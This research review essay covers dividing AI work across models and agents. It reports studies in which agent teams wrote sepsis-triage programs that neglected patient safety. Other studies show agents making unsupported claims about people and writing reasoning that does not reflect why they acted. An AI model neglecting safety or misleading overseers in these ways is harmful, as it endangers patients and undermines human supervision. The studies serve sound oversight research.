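In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose a similar structure, mainly to save energy and improve reasoning. They want many small models, each of which outperforms humans in a single field. Developers would build an explicit map of the field's concepts and how they relate, then generate exercises from the map and train a small model on them. A front-end model would divide a user's question, send the parts to the right specialists and combine their answers. Some of the models could run on a phone.

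The main argument of the March 2026 proposal is that large models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have rigorous abstractions. Other fields need someone to construct those abstractions. Large models have produced much stronger mathematics since then, but that doesn't test the claim about other fields.

These specialist models would contain different knowledge, unlike copies of one model given different roles, so the economists' case for dividing labour applies to them. The weak point is the front-end model. If a patient's rash is a side effect of a heart drug, a front end that doesn't link the rash to the drug will send the question to the dermatology model and never to the cardiology one.

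Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, asks which parts of a task need a language model at all. The system in the experiment edits 3D scenes. When a user types a request, it has to work out which objects the request refers to, which operation to apply and what values to use. Gowda first had nine models do the whole job, then moved the lookup of objects and the choice of operation into an ordinary program wherever the request was unambiguous. These are the scores of the smallest model, which has about 500 million parameters, and the best one, Claude Fable 5.1:

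| Part of the task | Smallest model, whole job | Smallest model, with program | Fable 5.1, whole job | Fable 5.1, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Finding the objects | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Extracting the values | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Handling several edits at once | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Naming an unlabelled part | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
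| All 88 requests | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

When the program decides something before the model sees the request, every model gets the same result, which Gowda calls parity by construction. The smallest model improved greatly, and a full run took 11 seconds instead of 92.

Fable gained only one point. The program found five more of the right objects than Fable had, but it chose the right operation in only 19 of 22 cases, while Fable alone had chosen correctly in all 22. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a developer using a strong model should give the program only the work it does better than the model. The method also needs someone to name the objects in the scene beforehand. Photographs don't come with such labels, and naming parts was the one task that still clearly depended on the model's ability.

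### Who should choose the pieces

A program written by hand doesn't improve when a better model comes out. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more general argument against hand-built structure in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but as computers became more powerful, general methods based on search and learning did much better. Sutton concluded that researchers should build systems that can discover structure themselves instead of building in what people have already discovered.

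Gowda's program is a small example of the problem, because its rules now make Fable worse at choosing an operation. But Sutton's argument is about who designs the pieces, not whether a system should have them. A trained model can learn to split a task, or write its own program to look up objects. Sutton was also describing progress over decades, so a hand-designed split that works well for six months may still be worth building. Training also cannot improve a lookup that is already exact.

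Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, apply Sutton's lesson to decomposition. They think current models could already do much more, but people manage them badly. Nearly all the software around these models contains a person's plan for dividing one kind of task, and the plan often breaks when the task or the model changes. The paper proposes training models to divide tasks themselves. People would still define which divisions are possible, for example by letting a model call copies of itself inside a loop.

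Their reasoning is the same as that behind the recursive systems described earlier: a good split turns an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces. They add that choosing the split must also be a familiar kind of task, or the difficulty just moves to that step.

In the main example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in a recursive system had to find one of eight similar items in a million tokens of text. It scored almost zero before training. After practising on texts of 32,000 tokens with only one item, it scored 100 per cent.

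That is impressive generalisation from such a small model, but searching a text is one of the easiest tasks to divide. GPT-6 Astra also does almost as well on this kind of test without a new way of splitting. Success on tasks where the best split is hard to see would support the hypothesis more strongly. The recursive experiments described earlier included some such tasks, and GPT-5.2's own splits made it much worse at mathematics until researchers gave it hints. This fits the claim that models need training in management, but it doesn't show that training would be enough.

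Even well-managed decomposition can fail if the model can't do the pieces reliably, which is why GPT-4o gained nothing from a good split of the share-price problems. Zhang and colleagues' claim is about frontier models, which should fail this way less often.

### Ideas that may need a larger mind

Some ideas may be out of reach however well someone divides the work. Wolfram (2025), in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, argues that for most of what happens in the world, the only general way to find the result is to work through every step. But many regularities allow a shortcut, and a concept is a name for one of these regularities. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while a bigger brain might work with millions of concepts and hold more of them in mind at once.

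The part of the essay most relevant to decomposition is about what Wolfram calls "grand analogies", such as applying an idea from relativity theory to biological evolution. Someone has to know both fields to notice such an analogy, and nobody can now learn the basics of every field. Wolfram thinks bigger brains or AI systems could do something here that people fundamentally can't.

Wolfram's argument supports using larger models more than it supports keeping tasks undivided, because copies of one model all have the same concepts. Any copy that knows physics and biology could connect relativity with evolution. But if two agents each find a surprising new laboratory result, someone has to see both results, or summaries detailed enough to show how they resemble each other.

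Models of different sizes could have trouble communicating. Wolfram points out that a mind with more concepts may need more words to explain them to others. A large model that hands work to a small one might therefore have to write long notes or leave out the idea that made its plan work.

Wolfram also gives several reasons to doubt that a bigger brain is always necessary. Abstraction lets people reason about many things at once, and education can make a difficult idea easy. Most advanced abstractions turn out to use familiar patterns of reasoning, and the hardest calculations are beyond any brain. Wolfram illustrates the limits of human brains with quadcopters, which people never managed to control until digital flight controllers took over most of the work. The example can also support the opposite conclusion, since a good module made a bigger brain unnecessary.

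The essay includes no experiment comparing a divided reasoner with an undivided one. It makes a plausible case that some ideas require a reasoner to consider more information at once, but it doesn't indicate how many useful ideas do.

### Checking the steps or the result

Ought prefers to split work into small pieces because people can supervise them. In what it calls a process-based system, the work is split in a way that people understand, and they supervise the reasoning steps directly. In an outcome-based system, training optimises the whole system end to end, and people supervise only the final results.

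Suppose a city asks an AI system where to build a flood barrier. Nobody will know for decades whether the advice was good, but an engineer can check today whether the system used the right rainfall records and calculated the water levels correctly. A person who judges the system only by its final report may also reward a persuasive mistake as much as a correct answer.

The main difficulty is that end-to-end training may produce better systems wherever results are easy to measure. Alignment researchers argued about this online in 2023. One side expected that models, having learned to reason by imitating people, would keep using steps and tools that people could follow. It gave a 50 per cent chance that splitting tasks between separate contexts would obviously help about as much as chain of thought. The other side expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would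 move planning inside the model and make its written reasoning less faithful.

Both sides were partly right. Agents still write plans and delegate subtasks in ordinary language, but developers often train them on results, so a modular system isn't necessarily a process-based one. For example, Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model to reason in chunks without supervising what it carried from one chunk to the next.

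A step may also be clear without being the real reason for an answer. If a user mentions a favourite supplier and the agent gives six sensible reasons for choosing it, a reviewer can check all six and still not know whether the agent would have chosen it without the hint.

Separate contexts offer some protection, because an agent that compares prices without seeing the user's preference can't be influenced by it. If the next agent receives only a table of prices, any information it has about the suppliers' offers must have come through that table. But the flow of information is visible only at the handoffs, and each agent's written reasoning can be as misleading as before.

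The most accurate chunk size may not be the safest. As models get better at using long contexts, the most accurate size may grow, which leaves a supervisor fewer boundaries between chunks to inspect. A developer who wants these inspections may have to accept some loss of performance.

### A team that leaves safety to someone else

Even perfect checks of each piece can miss a fault that exists only in the finished system. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

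Nobody can achieve both goals, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27, which already brings the average cost to $1,445.

In each team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. The coders couldn't message one another. All nine agents used the same Claude model, and Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and design about 30 times.

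With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A second task was to recommend news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's ability nor its results on another task would have told a developer how safely its teams would behave. (The safety target on this task was also impossible. Half of the 90 test articles were misinformation, so any list of 50 had to contain about 10 per cent, and the target was 5.)

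Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Accounting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

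This explanation is convincing but not proven. Agents that already put patients first may be more likely to run tests, so the testing may not have caused the better scores. Sonnet also had each program's final result when it read the transcripts. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The definition of safety also matters, because a program that misses more cases costs less, and the study treats the single agent's balance between the two as the right one.

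Srinivasan and colleagues tried having coders review one another's work, giving each coder a separate reviewer, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back into the single agents' range. On the news task, it brought every model's team within a few points of the single agents except Opus 4.6's, which remained 8 points behind.

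The two changes seem to work differently. Appointing a safety lead made teams more likely to test the program and fix the problems they found. The document alone didn't have this effect, and probably just made coders more cautious about their own modules.

A third set of tasks involved writing consulting proposals on topics ranging from a car plant's waste management to evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals got lower ethics scores than the single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's. Without the ethics lead, the gap was smaller for most of the other models.

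A safety lead adds some integrated reasoning to a divided team, because one agent looks at the whole program and can act on what it finds. These results are therefore a strong argument against relying on local checks alone, but a weaker one against decomposition. The study used only Claude models. Its software tasks were also small enough for one agent, so we don't know how well a single lead could oversee a project too large to fit in its context.

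### Agents that act for different people

Some systems are divided because their users are different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one coordinator serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings:

- Researchers share a limited budget of tokens for their computing jobs.
- Programmers need to test and merge their changes before a deadline.
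- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- A group arranges a meal order, restaurant reservation or trip through personal assistants.

The table gives the results for the first three settings when agents could send messages. The clinic score is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new appointment. The other two scores are percentages of the best possible value.

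| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. With the token budget, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16 with Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the merging task, teams rarely put the most valuable changes first, although the coordinator almost always did.

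At the clinic, agents often had the information they needed and didn't use it. When a patient's details arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient, the last agent to handle the case had all the facts about its urgency 57 per cent of the time. The handoff tax can't explain those failures. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't message one another (81.0 against 69.5 per cent), although the agents could still share notes in patients' records.

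For the personal assistants, timing was a large part of the problem. In at least 94 per cent of cases, other agents sent the user's request to the agent placing the order, but in only 47 to 67 per cent did the request enter that agent's context before it ordered.

An AI judge also found that the assistants made unsupported claims about people in 58 per cent of Opus 5's team runs and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Paliskara and colleagues didn't compare the judge's decisions with human ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, the results suggest that anyone who supervises a team by reading its messages could be misled.

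Copies of one model can also fail because they choose too similarly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared a resource that let them complete up to eight jobs. Groups running the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number in its prompt, and fell to 5.1 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers barely changed how often agents requested the main option overall, so they seem to have helped by spreading requests more evenly between groups. The different numbers had no effect on Claude Haiku, which chose the same option every time.

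Paliskara and colleagues found an effective remedy for each setting, but none that worked in all of them. Adding a lead with instructions to prioritise valuable jobs raised teams of four and eight above the coordinator on the token budget. At the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. Only the teams received these instructions, so we can't tell how much they would have helped the coordinator.

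A lead agent isn't always possible when agents belong to different people, and it didn't solve the assistants' problem. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and allowed only a lead to check out, 47.4 per cent honoured the request, about the same as the 45.5 per cent that did so when rerun unchanged. The figure rose to 73.1 per cent with a simple rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.
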